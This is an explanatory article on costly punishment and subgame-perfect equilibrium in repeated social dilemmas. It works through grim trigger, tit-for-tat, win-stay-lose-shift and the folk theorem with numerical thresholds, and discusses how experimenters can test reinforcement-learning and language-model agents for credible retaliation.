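# Costly punishment and subgame-perfect play in social dilemmas, and how to test AI agents for it

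## Repeated games, threats and credibility

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by not cooperating, yet all of them end up worse off when nobody cooperates. Two fishing fleets that draw on the same stock face this problem, as do two firms that would both profit from high prices but could each win customers by undercutting the other. Countries face social dilemmas too. In the 1994 *Award ceremony speech* for the Nobel prize in economics, Mäler named trade wars and excessive pollution as examples.

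Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It usually explains cooperation between self-interested parties by saying that they will meet again and that each expects the other to retaliate against a defection. This explanation relies heavily on retaliation that may never happen, so theorists want to know whether the players would actually retaliate. Their standard test is subgame perfection, a condition that the German economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. Researchers have compared its predictions with the behaviour of people and, more recently, of reinforcement learners (AI programs that learn from rewards by trial and error) and agents built on language models.

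### The prisoner's dilemma

In the simplest social dilemma, two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from a laboratory experiment in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011). The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the session, and the table uses 40. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

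| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 40, 40 | 12, 50 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 50 by defecting and 40 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 earns 25 by defecting and 12 by cooperating. Player 1 therefore earns more by defecting whatever player 2 does, and the same is true for player 2. So both defect and get 25 each, although they would get 40 each if both cooperated.

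### Repetition and strategies

In a repeated game, the same players face the same game (the "stage game") round after round and can react to what happened before. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight players put on the next round relative to the present one. δ can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round, which is how experimenters use it. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's sessions, a computer drew a random number after each round to decide whether the game went on, with a continuation chance of 1/2 in some sessions and 3/4 in others.

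A player who gets the same payoff x in every round has a total of x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ), which is 4x when δ = 3/4. Each player's total is then 160 if both players cooperate forever and 100 if both defect forever.

The random ending matters because it leaves the players no known last round from which to reason backwards. If both players know which round is the last, nothing they do in it can affect later play, so self-interested players defect. Because they will defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, they cannot deter defection in the round before by threatening to retaliate. They therefore defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

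In game theory, a strategy is a full plan that specifies a move for every possible history of play. For two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy needs five instructions, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the first round. For three rounds it needs 21. Some of these instructions cover histories that the plan itself would never bring about. For example, a player who intends to cooperate in round one still needs an instruction for what to do in round two after having defected in round one.

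A long plan can have a short description. For example, the plan economists call "grim" is to cooperate until any player defects, then defect forever. It is harsher than related, better-known plans such as tit-for-tat. When two grim players meet, they cooperate in every round, so neither ever has to follow the instruction to defect forever.

A situation is on path if it arises when everybody follows their strategy, and off path if it arises only after somebody has departed from theirs. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, stresses that an equilibrium includes both the equilibrium path, which is the course that play takes, and each player's responses to departures from it. Those responses determine whether staying on the path is worthwhile.

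### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, motivates the definition by asking what advice a theory could give to all players at once. If nobody outside the game can enforce an agreement, it must be advice that no player wants to ignore when the others follow it.

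In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection is subgame perfect. When the game is repeated, grim play by both players can be too. With δ = 3/4 again, a player who sticks to the plan gets 160 on average. A player who defects at once gets 50 now and 25 in every later round, or 50 + 75 = 125 on average. Defecting later only postpones the loss. For these payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette put the lowest δ at which players can sustain cooperation at 0.4, so a continuation chance of 1/2 is enough.

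Two players who always defect are also in a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. The theory does not predict which of these outcomes players will reach, and people do not reliably reach the better one. Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each. As the students gained experience, cooperation fell to low levels in games where no equilibrium allowed it, but in games where one did, it sometimes rose and sometimes stayed low. Never cooperating therefore does not by itself put an agent in conflict with equilibrium theory.

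### A threat that nobody would carry out

Nash equilibrium has a weakness when players move in sequence. Rasmusen illustrates it with an incumbent monopolist and a firm considering entry into its market. The monopoly is worth 300 to the incumbent, and entry costs the newcomer 10. After entry, the two firms split 100 evenly if the incumbent shares the market, and neither earns anything from sales if it starts a price war.

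| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 300 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares the market | 40 | 50 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent starts a price war | −10 | 0 |

Suppose the incumbent plans to fight any entry and the entrant stays out. The entrant cannot gain by entering, because it would lose 10. The incumbent cannot gain by changing its plan either, because it earns 300 as long as the entrant stays out, whether or not it plans to fight. These strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which the threat of a price war keeps the entrant out.

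If the entrant comes in anyway, the incumbent gets 0 from fighting and 50 from sharing, so it shares. An entrant who can work this out will ignore the threat, enter and collect 40. Entering and sharing is the game's other Nash equilibrium, and Rasmusen argues that it is the only reasonable one. His argument depends on the game being a single episode that nobody expects to be repeated. If the incumbent could commit in advance to fighting, it would be playing a different game, and its threat would work.

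A Nash equilibrium can include a threat that isn't credible because its definition compares whole plans before play begins. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent earns 300 whether it planned to fight or to share.

### Subgame perfection

Selten's remedy was to require a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is the rest of the game from any point at which every player knows what has happened so far. In a repeated game where players see all past moves, a new subgame starts after every history. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players would never reach by following these strategies. The incumbent's threat fails this test because, in the subgame after entry, fighting earns the incumbent 0 and sharing earns it 50.

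Subgame perfectness came out of Selten's work on competition between a few firms in a market with demand inertia, where past prices affect present sales. In the autobiographical note *Reinhard Selten*, he recalls running experiments on this problem in the early 1960s and finding the full game too hard to analyse. He solved a simplified version and found an equilibrium that looked natural, but the game had many others, so he defined subgame perfectness to describe what set his solution apart. He published the work in 1965 and did not suspect that people would later cite the paper almost exclusively for that definition.

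Subgame perfection changed how economists analysed threats. According to Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, economists who had studied entry assumed that incumbents kept newcomers out with low prices, without asking why a newcomer should expect prices to stay low after it entered. The entry game shows that the order of moves matters. Theorists had treated that order as a detail of notation and assumed that a table of strategies and payoffs captured everything important about a game.

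Selten found his definition incomplete. When some players do not know exactly what others have done, a game may have few points from which a separate subgame can start. Sometimes the only subgame is the whole game, and subgame perfection adds nothing to Nash equilibrium. Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) therefore introduced a stricter condition, now known as trembling-hand perfection. Roughly, it requires that the strategies still make sense when every player has a very small chance of making a mistake. In the entry game, even a tiny chance that the entrant comes in by accident makes the plan to share better than the plan to fight. Selten conceded that his earlier use of "perfect" had been premature, and renamed the 1965 concept "subgame perfect".

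The 1965 definition of subgame perfection applies readily to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with visible moves, because every round starts new subgames. The 1975 paper's idea that players sometimes make mistakes is still useful to experimenters. When they force a trained agent to defect once to see how its partner responds, they are introducing such a mistake deliberately.

### Unused threats and incredible threats

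Unused threats and incredible threats are easy to confuse because neither leads to visible punishment. A threat goes unused when the other player believes it and complies, so there is nothing to punish. An incredible threat is one that the player making it would not carry out if tested. Subgame perfection excludes only incredible threats.

The grim plan contains an unused threat that is credible, meaning that the punisher does at least as well by carrying it out as by withholding it. Gul explains that once somebody has defected, each grim player expects the other to defect in every later round. Against such an opponent, defecting earns 25 a round and cooperating earns 12, so each player does best to keep punishing. The incumbent's threat of a price war is also unused as long as the entrant stays out, but it is not credible.

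A record of peaceful play is therefore weak evidence about threats. Two grim players will cooperate with each other in every round, but so will two players who would cooperate even if the other defected, with no threat involved. A threat can also succeed without being credible, because an entrant may misjudge the incumbent. Telling these cases apart requires finding out what the players do off path.

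### Withdrawal of cooperation and costly punishment

In the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a defector only by withdrawing cooperation, which means defecting in later rounds. This requires no special action, and the punisher may well want to defect anyway, because defecting is always the better move within a single round.

Costly punishment is a separate action in which a player gives up some of their own payoff to reduce another player's. Suppose, for illustration, that after each round of the same game either player may give up 5 points to take 15 from the other. Because punishing never raises the punisher's payoff in that round, it is credible only if the punisher makes up the 5 points later, for instance because the other player then behaves better or because failing to punish would lead to something worse.

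The term "costly punishment" can mislead, because withdrawing cooperation also loses the punisher points. Two grim-trigger players in mutual defection each get 15 points a round less than when they cooperated. Neither can recover those points by returning to cooperation alone, which would lose that player a further 13 points a round. Costly punishment is a harder threat to believe because a player can avoid losing points simply by not punishing.

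### What a test can find

Punishment is unprofitable when the agent would earn more by withholding it. For example, an agent punishes unprofitably if it spends 5 points to take 15 from a defector when both players know that the game is over. Unprofitable punishment departs from subgame perfection, whichever equilibrium the experimenter had in mind.

Whether punishment is unprofitable depends on what counts as payoff. When Dal Bó and Fréchette calculate the equilibria, they explicitly assume that the points in the table were everything the subjects obtained from the game. Someone who also gets satisfaction from hurting a cheat has different payoffs, and the same punishment may be rational for them. Experimenters often face this problem with people. The calculation is easier to defend for a reinforcement learner, because the designer specifies the reward.

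Missing punishment means that the agent does not carry out the punishment that the equilibrium under test requires. For example, an experimenter testing for grim play might make one of two cooperating agents defect once. If the other agent goes on cooperating, its punishment is missing. This does not rule out subgame-perfect play, because a repeated game can have many subgame-perfect equilibria, and the agent might be following one in which the punishment is milder or comes later. The experimenter therefore has to specify beforehand which equilibrium is being tested and observe more than one round. If the agent never responds, a partner could take 50 points in every round while the agent gets 12, and the earlier cooperation did not depend on a threat from that agent.

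## How to check whether a punishment is credible

Subgame perfection requires a Nash equilibrium after every history, and an endlessly repeated game has infinitely many histories. For most strategies that researchers discuss, a few lines of arithmetic are still enough, because the strategy prescribes the same behaviour after many histories and only single-round deviations need checking.

The procedure has three steps:

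1. Write the players' strategies as a small set of states. A state records whatever part of the past the players still react to. For each state, note what each player does and which state comes next.
2. Compute the value of each state, meaning the discounted total that a player gets from there on if everybody follows their strategy. It equals the payoff in the current round plus δ times the value of the next state.
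3. In each state, let one player make the other move once and then return to the strategy. This earns the payoff of that round plus δ times the value of the state it leads to. If the total is higher than the value from step 2 in any state, the strategies are not subgame-perfect. If it is higher in none, they are.

Step 3 is the one-shot deviation check. The "grim" plan, formally called grim trigger, needs only two states. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) divides all possible histories into those after which the plan requires cooperation and those after which it requires defection. Strategies that react only to the previous round need at most four states, one for each outcome of that round. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) labels these CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first, and uses them to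 describe what learning algorithms do. In CD, for example, the player has just cooperated and the other has just defected.

The examples below use the payoffs from the earlier table, written as letters so that the results can be applied to other games: T = 50 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 40 for mutual cooperation, P = 25 for mutual defection and S = 12 for cooperating against a defector. The game is symmetric, so checking one player is enough in most of the examples, where both players use the same strategy.

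### Why single departures are enough

The check still works when a player could gain more by departing from a strategy in several rounds than by departing once. *Repeated Games*, a course handout from the London School of Economics, gives a short proof.

Suppose a player gains from a sequence of departures that eventually stops. After the last one, the player returns to the strategy, so the last one is a single departure starting in the state where it happens. If it raises the player's payoff from that point on, checking single departures will reveal it. If it doesn't, the player can drop it without loss, and the shorter sequence is still profitable. By repeating this argument, we either find a single departure that raises the player's payoff or shorten the sequence to one departure, which must raise the payoff because the shortened sequence is still profitable.

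For endless sequences of departures, the argument also needs discounting. Suppose a player raises their discounted total by 10 points by departing forever. Since δ is below 1 and each round's payoffs are bounded, there is some round after which nothing the player does can change that total by more than 5 points. The player can return to the strategy from that round on and keep at least 5 points of the gain. The departures are now finite in number, so the previous argument applies.

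Without discounting, the check can fail. The LSE handout describes a one-player game in which the player chooses a or b in every round and gets 1 if she chooses a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. If she always chooses b, she gets 0, and no single switch to a improves her payoff, even though always choosing a would earn her 1. *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining* (Manea, 2016) gives the general requirement, continuity at infinity, which means that the effect of differences in play on the total payoff must shrink to zero as those differences move further into the future. Every repeated game with bounded payoffs and δ below 1 meets this requirement.

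The proof also shows why the check has to cover every state. A departure that is unprofitable by itself may be profitable when combined with a later one, in a state the players would never have reached by following their strategies. Tit-for-tat is an example, discussed below.

### Grim trigger

Grim trigger has a cooperative state, which lasts until somebody defects, and a punishment state, which lasts forever. The cooperative state is worth 40/(1 − δ) and the punishment state 25/(1 − δ).

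In the cooperative state, a player who defects gets 50 now and then the value of the punishment state. Cooperation holds if

40/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + δ × 25/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 40 ≥ 50 − 25δ, or δ ≥ 10/25 = 0.4.

In the punishment state, a player can't gain by deviating at any δ, because cooperating alone yields 12 instead of 25 and the punishment continues regardless. Two players using grim trigger are therefore in a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 0.4.

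The result depends on exactly how the strategy is worded. Slantchev's lecture notes *Game Theory* (2004) distinguish grim trigger from a "naive" version in which a player reacts only to the other player's defections. Two naive players also cooperate forever, and neither gains by defecting first if δ is at least 0.4, so they too are in a Nash equilibrium. But a naive player who has just defected is supposed to cooperate in the next round, because the other player has not defected. The other player is about to defect forever, so cooperating would earn 12 and defecting earns 25, and the naive version therefore fails the check at every δ. The names vary between sources (in the LSE handout, "grim trigger" is the naive version and "modified grim trigger" is the other), so anyone running the check should work from the strategy's full instructions.

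A credible punishment can also be temporary. Under what Slantchev calls limited retaliation, both players defect for a fixed number of rounds after any defection and then cooperate again, whatever happened during those rounds. This is credible because a player who cooperates during the punishment loses 13 points and does not shorten it. It deters less than grim trigger because the defector gains 10 points at once and loses 15 per round only until the punishment ends. On the standard payoffs, one round of punishment is enough to deter defection if δ ≥ 0.67, two rounds if δ ≥ 0.46 and three if δ ≥ 0.42. Longer punishments bring the threshold closer to grim trigger's 0.4.

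Delaying punishment also weakens deterrence. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) analyses a version of grim in which each player responds to the outcome from two rounds earlier. A defector can then collect 50 twice before the other player reacts, so the threshold rises from 0.4 to the square root of 0.4, about 0.63.

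### Always cooperate

A player who always cooperates does the same thing after every history, so there is only one state, with a value of 40/(1 − δ). Defecting once earns 50 and leaves the future as it was. The strategy would pass only if

40 + δ × 40/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + δ × 40/(1 − δ),

that is, if 40 ≥ 50. The future cancels out, so patience makes no difference. Two players who always cooperate are not even in a Nash equilibrium. Always defecting passes for the corresponding reason: the future again cancels out, and 25 is more than 12.

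### Tit-for-tat

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If both players use it and one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting from then on. In the next round, the victim retaliates while the first defector copies the victim's earlier cooperation, and in the round after that they swap roles.

Call the value of the alternation A for the player who is about to get 50 and B for the player who is about to get 12. Then A = 50 + δB and B = 12 + δA. Solving these gives

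A = (50 + 12δ)/(1 − δ²) and B = (12 + 50δ)/(1 − δ²).

The four states produce these comparisons:

| Previous round, own move first | Move required | Value of following | Value of departing once | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | Cooperate | 40/(1 − δ) | A | δ ≥ 10/28 ≈ 0.36 |
| CD | Defect (punish) | A | 40/(1 − δ) | δ ≤ 10/28 |
| DC | Cooperate (accept punishment) | B | 25/(1 − δ) | δ ≥ 13/25 = 0.52 |
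| DD | Defect | 25/(1 − δ) | B | δ ≤ 13/25 |

Multiplying both sides of 40/(1 − δ) ≥ A by 1 − δ² gives the condition for CC, 40(1 + δ) ≥ 50 + 12δ, or 28δ ≥ 10. The condition for DC comes from 12 + 50δ ≥ 25(1 + δ) in the same way.

No δ satisfies all four conditions, because punishing a defector is optimal only if δ is at most about 0.36 and accepting punishment is optimal only if δ is at least 0.52. Tit-for-tat is therefore not subgame-perfect for any δ with these payoffs.

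Tit-for-tat is nevertheless a Nash equilibrium when δ ≥ 0.4. A player can try to exploit it by defecting forever or by alternating between defection and cooperation. Defecting forever earns 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ), the same as against grim trigger, and is unprofitable when δ ≥ 0.4. Alternating earns A and is unprofitable when δ ≥ 10/28.

Between these two values, checking only the cooperative state gives the wrong answer. At δ = 0.38, cooperating yields about 64.5 points. Defecting once and then returning to tit-for-tat yields less, about 63.8, but defecting forever yields more, about 65.3. The problem shows up when we check state DC, where a player who has just defected would rather keep defecting than accept the punishment.

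With more patient players, the threat of retaliation deters defection well, but carrying it out is unprofitable for the punisher. At δ = 3/4, mutual cooperation is worth 160 points and A is worth about 135, so a player who considers defecting expects to lose about 25 points by it. But a player whose partner has defected once can also get 160 by letting it pass, because the partner is about to cooperate again. Retaliating is worth only about 135, so the punisher loses the same 25 points that deterred the defection.

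The two amounts are equal because tit-for-tat treats a defection that starts a conflict the same way as one that answers it. Both lead to the same alternating defections, as the rows for CC and CD show, so if the alternation deters a player from defecting first, it equally deters a player from punishing. Grim trigger avoids this problem because both players defect after a violation, and a punisher who returned to cooperation alone would get nothing in return.

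A strategy can thus deter defection well and still fail the check. If an experimenter sees that an agent reliably retaliates and that opponents never gain by defecting against it, the experimenter has found effective deterrence. To find out whether the retaliation is credible, the experimenter also has to compare the agent's payoff from retaliating with its payoff from not retaliating.

Some textbook examples make tit-for-tat look better than this. Slantchev uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which the limits on δ from all four states coincide, so tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect only at δ = 1/2. If the temptation payoff rises from 3 to 4, tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect at any δ. The limits coincide only in games where T + S = R + P. To meet this condition, the standard table would need a cooperation reward of 37, and tit-for-tat would then be subgame-perfect only at δ = 0.52.

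### Win-stay-lose-shift

A player using win-stay-lose-shift cooperates in the first round. After that, the player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they made different moves. If both players use this strategy and one defects once, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again.

In states CC and DD, both players must cooperate, so each state is worth 40/(1 − δ). In CD and DC, both players must defect for one round before cooperation resumes, so each state is worth 25 + δ × 40/(1 − δ).

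In CC or DD, a player who defects gets 50, then 25, and then 40 in every later round. Someone who sticks to the strategy gets 40 throughout. From the third round on there is no difference, which leaves

40 + 40δ ≥ 50 + 25δ, or δ ≥ 10/15 ≈ 0.67.

In CD or DC, the player is supposed to defect. A player who cooperates instead earns 12 rather than 25, an immediate loss of 13 points. Because the players have again made different moves, they still have to go through the round of mutual defection before cooperation can resume, so the player loses a further 15δ in the next round. The punishment is therefore credible at every δ.

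Two players using win-stay-lose-shift are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 3/4, a defection lowers the player's total only slightly, from 160 to 158.75. Win-stay-lose-shift is a weaker deterrent than tit-for-tat, but the punisher wants to carry out its punishment. Kasberger and colleagues found that some simple reinforcement learners adopt win-stay-lose-shift.

### Thresholds for other games

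The same steps work for any prisoner's dilemma in which T > R > P > S. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) gives the formulas for grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift, and the tit-for-tat formulas come from replacing the numbers above with letters. The last three columns show the results for the three cooperation rewards that Dal Bó and Fréchette used, with the other payoffs kept at 50, 25 and 12.

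| Both players use | Requirement | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, subgame-perfect | δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat, Nash only | δ ≥ the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat, subgame-perfect | T + S = R + P and δ = (T − R)/(R − S) | never | never | never |
| Win-stay-lose-shift, subgame-perfect | δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) | never | 0.67 | 0.09 |
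| Always cooperate | none | never | never | never |

For win-stay-lose-shift, the formula gives a value below 1 only if 2R > T + P. With a reward of 32 it gives 18/7, but a discount factor can't exceed 1. Kasberger and colleagues describe the strategy as subgame-perfect with this reward and δ = 0.95, which appears to be a mistake. A player who defects once gains 18 points immediately and loses only 7 in the next round, after which both players cooperate again. Anyone who uses such a label to judge whether an agent is rational should recompute the threshold for the payoffs in use.

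The results also depend on whom a player faces, because subgame perfection is a property of a combination of strategies, not of a single strategy. Slantchev checks a tit-for-tat player paired with a grim-trigger player. If the tit-for-tat player defects once, tit-for-tat requires it to cooperate in the next round, but its partner will now defect forever, so cooperating only loses points. This pair fails at every δ, although two grim-trigger players would pass.

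### Games with a known last round

The earlier argument that a known last round undoes cooperation is called backward induction. The one-shot deviation check gives the same result if the state includes the number of rounds left. Grim trigger fails in the last round at every δ, because defecting earns 50, cooperating earns 40, and nobody can punish afterwards.

If both players instead defect in the last round, a player in the round before gets 40 + 25δ from cooperating and 50 + 25δ from defecting, so defecting is better. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which both players defect after every history.

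Allowing non-credible threats would not sustain cooperation here. Slantchev shows that every Nash equilibrium of this game, subgame-perfect or not, leads to defection in every round. A player who always defects gets at least 25 a round whatever the other player does. When both always defect, each already gets 25, so neither can threaten the other with anything worse.

Backward induction undoes cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma because the one-round game has only one equilibrium, so the players' choices in the last round cannot depend on earlier behaviour. It does not always undo cooperation when the one-round game has several equilibria, because the players can use a good one in the last round as a reward and a bad one as a punishment.

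The LSE handout gives an example with three moves, here called X, Y and Z:

| | Other plays X | Other plays Y | Other plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays X** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 6 |
| **Player plays Y** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **Player plays Z** | 6, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, both players choosing Y is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Z. Both choosing X is not an equilibrium, because a player can switch to Z and get 6 instead of 5. Now suppose they play exactly two rounds and plan to choose X in the first, then Y in the second if both chose X and Z otherwise. Following the plan earns 5 + 4δ and switching to Z in the first round earns 6 + δ, so the plan holds if δ ≥ 1/3. The punishment is credible even though no rounds follow it, because a player who expects the other to choose Z earns 1 by choosing Z and 0 by choosing anything else.

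Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved a much more general result in *Finitely Repeated Games*. Under fairly weak conditions, a long enough finitely repeated game has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any combination that meets two requirements. The combination must be possible in the one-round game, and it must give each player more than the lowest payoff the other players can hold them to. Smith (1995) later worked out exactly which games allow this in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*. The standard prisoner's dilemma is not among them, because its only one-round equilibrium is mutual defection.

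## Why equilibrium cooperation depends on punishment that never happens

Two players who cooperate in every round never punish each other, but their cooperation is an equilibrium only because each would punish the other for defecting. A single inequality shows why.

Take a round of the standard game in which the plan tells both players to cooperate. Write V(C) for the total a player can expect from the next round on after cooperating, and V(D) for the total after defecting. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting only if

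40 + δV(C) ≥ 50 + δV(D), or δ[V(C) − V(D)] ≥ 10.

Defecting brings 10 extra points now, so the future after a defection must be worse than the future after cooperation by at least 10 points, after discounting. At δ = 3/4, this means V(C) must exceed V(D) by at least 13.3 points. If the gap is smaller, a player gains by defecting, and the strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any strategies, however complicated, because the players' plans always determine V(C) and V(D).

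### How little the argument requires

Some loss has to follow a defection, but it can be brief and small. A defector loses 15 points in the single round of mutual defection under win-stay-lose-shift, just above the 13.3 needed to deter defection at δ = 3/4. Grim trigger imposes a loss of 60 points, more than four times what is needed.

The punisher need not lose anything either. Suppose that a player who departs from the plan alone must cooperate for one round while the other defects, after which both cooperate again. If the player being punished defects instead, the punishment starts over. At δ = 3/4, the defector's total from the punishment round on is 132 instead of 160, while the victim's rises to 170, so the victim prefers to punish. The defector accepts the punishment because defecting again would earn 25 and restart it, for a total of 124. This plan passes the one-shot deviation check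 when δ is at least 13/28, or about 0.46.

In a repeated game, the stage game never changes, so a player who defects can only lose later through what other players do. In many real dilemmas, players' actions also change the game itself. A fleet that overfishes has fewer fish to catch next year even if no other fleet retaliates, so it may hold back without any threat. An experimenter who wants to study threats in such a setting has to separate losses caused by retaliation from losses caused by changes in the game.

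### The folk theorem

The prospect of a loss can keep players cooperating, but it can also keep them following many other plans, and the folk theorem describes how many. It is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

The theorem concerns average payoffs. A player's average is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, so someone who gets 40 in every round has an average of 40. A combination of averages, one for each player, has to meet two conditions:

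- **Feasibility.** Some mixture of the stage game's outcomes must produce it. In the standard game nobody can average 60, because no outcome pays more than 50.
- **Individual rationality.** Each player must get more than their minmax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the standard game this is 25. The worst player 2 can do to player 1 is defect, and player 1's best response is to defect too.

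Any combination of payoffs that meets both conditions is the average payoff of some Nash equilibrium, provided δ is close enough to 1. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, call it obvious that equilibrium payoffs must be feasible and individually rational. A player getting less than the minmax value could always do better by playing a best response in every round. They find it surprising that so little else is required.

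*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the proof in a few lines. The players follow a pattern of moves that produces the desired average payoffs. If one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax value forever. A sufficiently patient player would lose more from this punishment than it could gain from any single departure.

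The pattern does not have to be fair. Suppose player 2 cooperates in every round while player 1 alternates between cooperating and defecting. Player 1 then averages 45 points a round and player 2 averages 26. If any deviation leads to permanent mutual defection, which gives each player 25 points a round, player 2 still does best to comply when δ is at least 0.944.

### Returning to the one-round equilibrium

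The proof establishes a Nash equilibrium, but the punishers may not want to carry out their threat. The LSE handout illustrates this with a small market game taken from Abreu. Two firms choose low, medium or high output, and high output lowers the price for both.

| | Firm 2: low | Firm 2: medium | Firm 2: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: low** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| **Firm 1: medium** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
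| **Firm 1: high** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The firms would like to keep output low and earn 10 each, but either can earn 15 by switching to medium while the other stays low. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both choose medium output and earn 7 each. The minmax value is 0, because a firm's best response to high output is low output, which earns it nothing.

Suppose firm 2 threatens to produce high output forever if firm 1 departs from low output. If firm 1 departed, it would get 15 once and 0 afterwards, so the threat deters it whenever δ ≥ 1/3. But while firm 1 responds with low output, firm 2 earns 7 a round from high output and could earn 15 from medium, so it would not go through with the punishment.

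In 1971, James Friedman proposed a simpler threat, in which everyone responds to any departure by playing an equilibrium of the one-round game forever. Grim trigger is this threat applied to the prisoner's dilemma, and the general version is credible for the same reason. Friedman claimed only that his strategies formed a Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that they are also subgame-perfect. In the market game, low output is worth 10 a round and departing is worth 15(1 − δ) + 7δ, so cooperation holds if δ ≥ 5/8.

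Friedman's method can support any feasible combination of payoffs that gives every player more than the one-round equilibrium does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the method covers everything the folk theorem allows, because mutual defection holds both players to their minmax value of 25. In the market game, it leaves out every outcome that gives a firm between 0 and 7, and it cannot sustain low output when δ is below 0.625. To overcome either limit, the players need a punishment harsher than the one-round equilibrium and a reason to carry it out.

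### Punishing and rewarding the punishers

One way to motivate punishers is to threaten them as well. If a player deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax value just long enough to wipe out the gain. Anyone who fails to help punish the deviator is punished next, as is anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, used this idea to prove the folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibria when players do not discount the future.

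When players discount future payoffs, the chain of threats can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin show this in a two-player game with moves a and b. Both players get 1 if both choose a, and −1 if both choose b. If they choose differently, the player who chose a gets 0 and the other gets −2. Suppose they mix between both playing a and both playing b so that each averages 0.1. A player who chooses a when both should choose b gains 1 point. The other player can punish this by playing b, which holds the offender to 0 instead of 0.1, but the punisher loses 2 points a round.

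Even without discounting, a punishment must last 10 rounds to cancel the gain from deviating. Getting the punisher to endure those 10 rounds takes the threat of a second punishment lasting about 220 rounds, and enforcing the second takes the threat of a third lasting about 4,600. When players discount the future, distant rounds add little to a punishment, so at any fixed discount factor δ below 1, some threat in the chain is too weak to deter deviation.

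For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin avoid the chain by using the same punishment for every departure:

1. Both players follow the agreed pattern.
2. If either departs, each holds the other to the minmax value for a fixed number of rounds.
3. They then return to the agreed pattern. If either departs during the punishment, it starts again from its first round.

A player who deviates in step 2 gets at most the minmax value in that round, because the other player is already holding them to it. Deviating also delays the return to the agreed pattern, so both players want to finish the punishment.

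In the market game, one round of punishment is enough. Each firm punishes the other by producing high output, so both get −15, and then both return to low output. The average value of this sequence is −15(1 − δ) + 10δ. A firm that switches to low output during the punishment gets 0 that round and then faces the same punishment again, so switching is unprofitable as long as this average is not negative, which requires δ ≥ 0.60. The LSE handout shows that a firm that would accept the punishment also has no reason to depart from low output in the first place.

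With three or more players, there may be no set of moves that holds everyone to their minmax value at once. Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player game in which the theorem itself fails. Each player chooses one of two options, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so the minmax value is 0. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4.

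Whatever probabilities the players use, at least two of them must choose the same action with probability at least 1/2. The third can choose that action too and get at least 1/4 in that round. Let w be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Because payoffs are identical, the others cannot punish the third player without punishing themselves, and they cannot hold that player's average payoff below w afterwards. So w must be at least (1 − δ)/4 + δw, which means w is at least 1/4.

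Fudenberg and Maskin rule out such cases by requiring that the set of possible payoffs have as many dimensions as there are players. Roughly, this means that the players can raise one player's payoff without raising everybody else's in step. They can then reward those who punish:

1. Everybody follows the agreed pattern.
2. If player j departs, the others hold j to the minmax value for long enough to cancel the gain.
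3. Everybody then moves permanently to a new pattern. It gives j less than the original agreement did, and gives each of the punishers a small bonus that they would not have had if they had been the ones punished.
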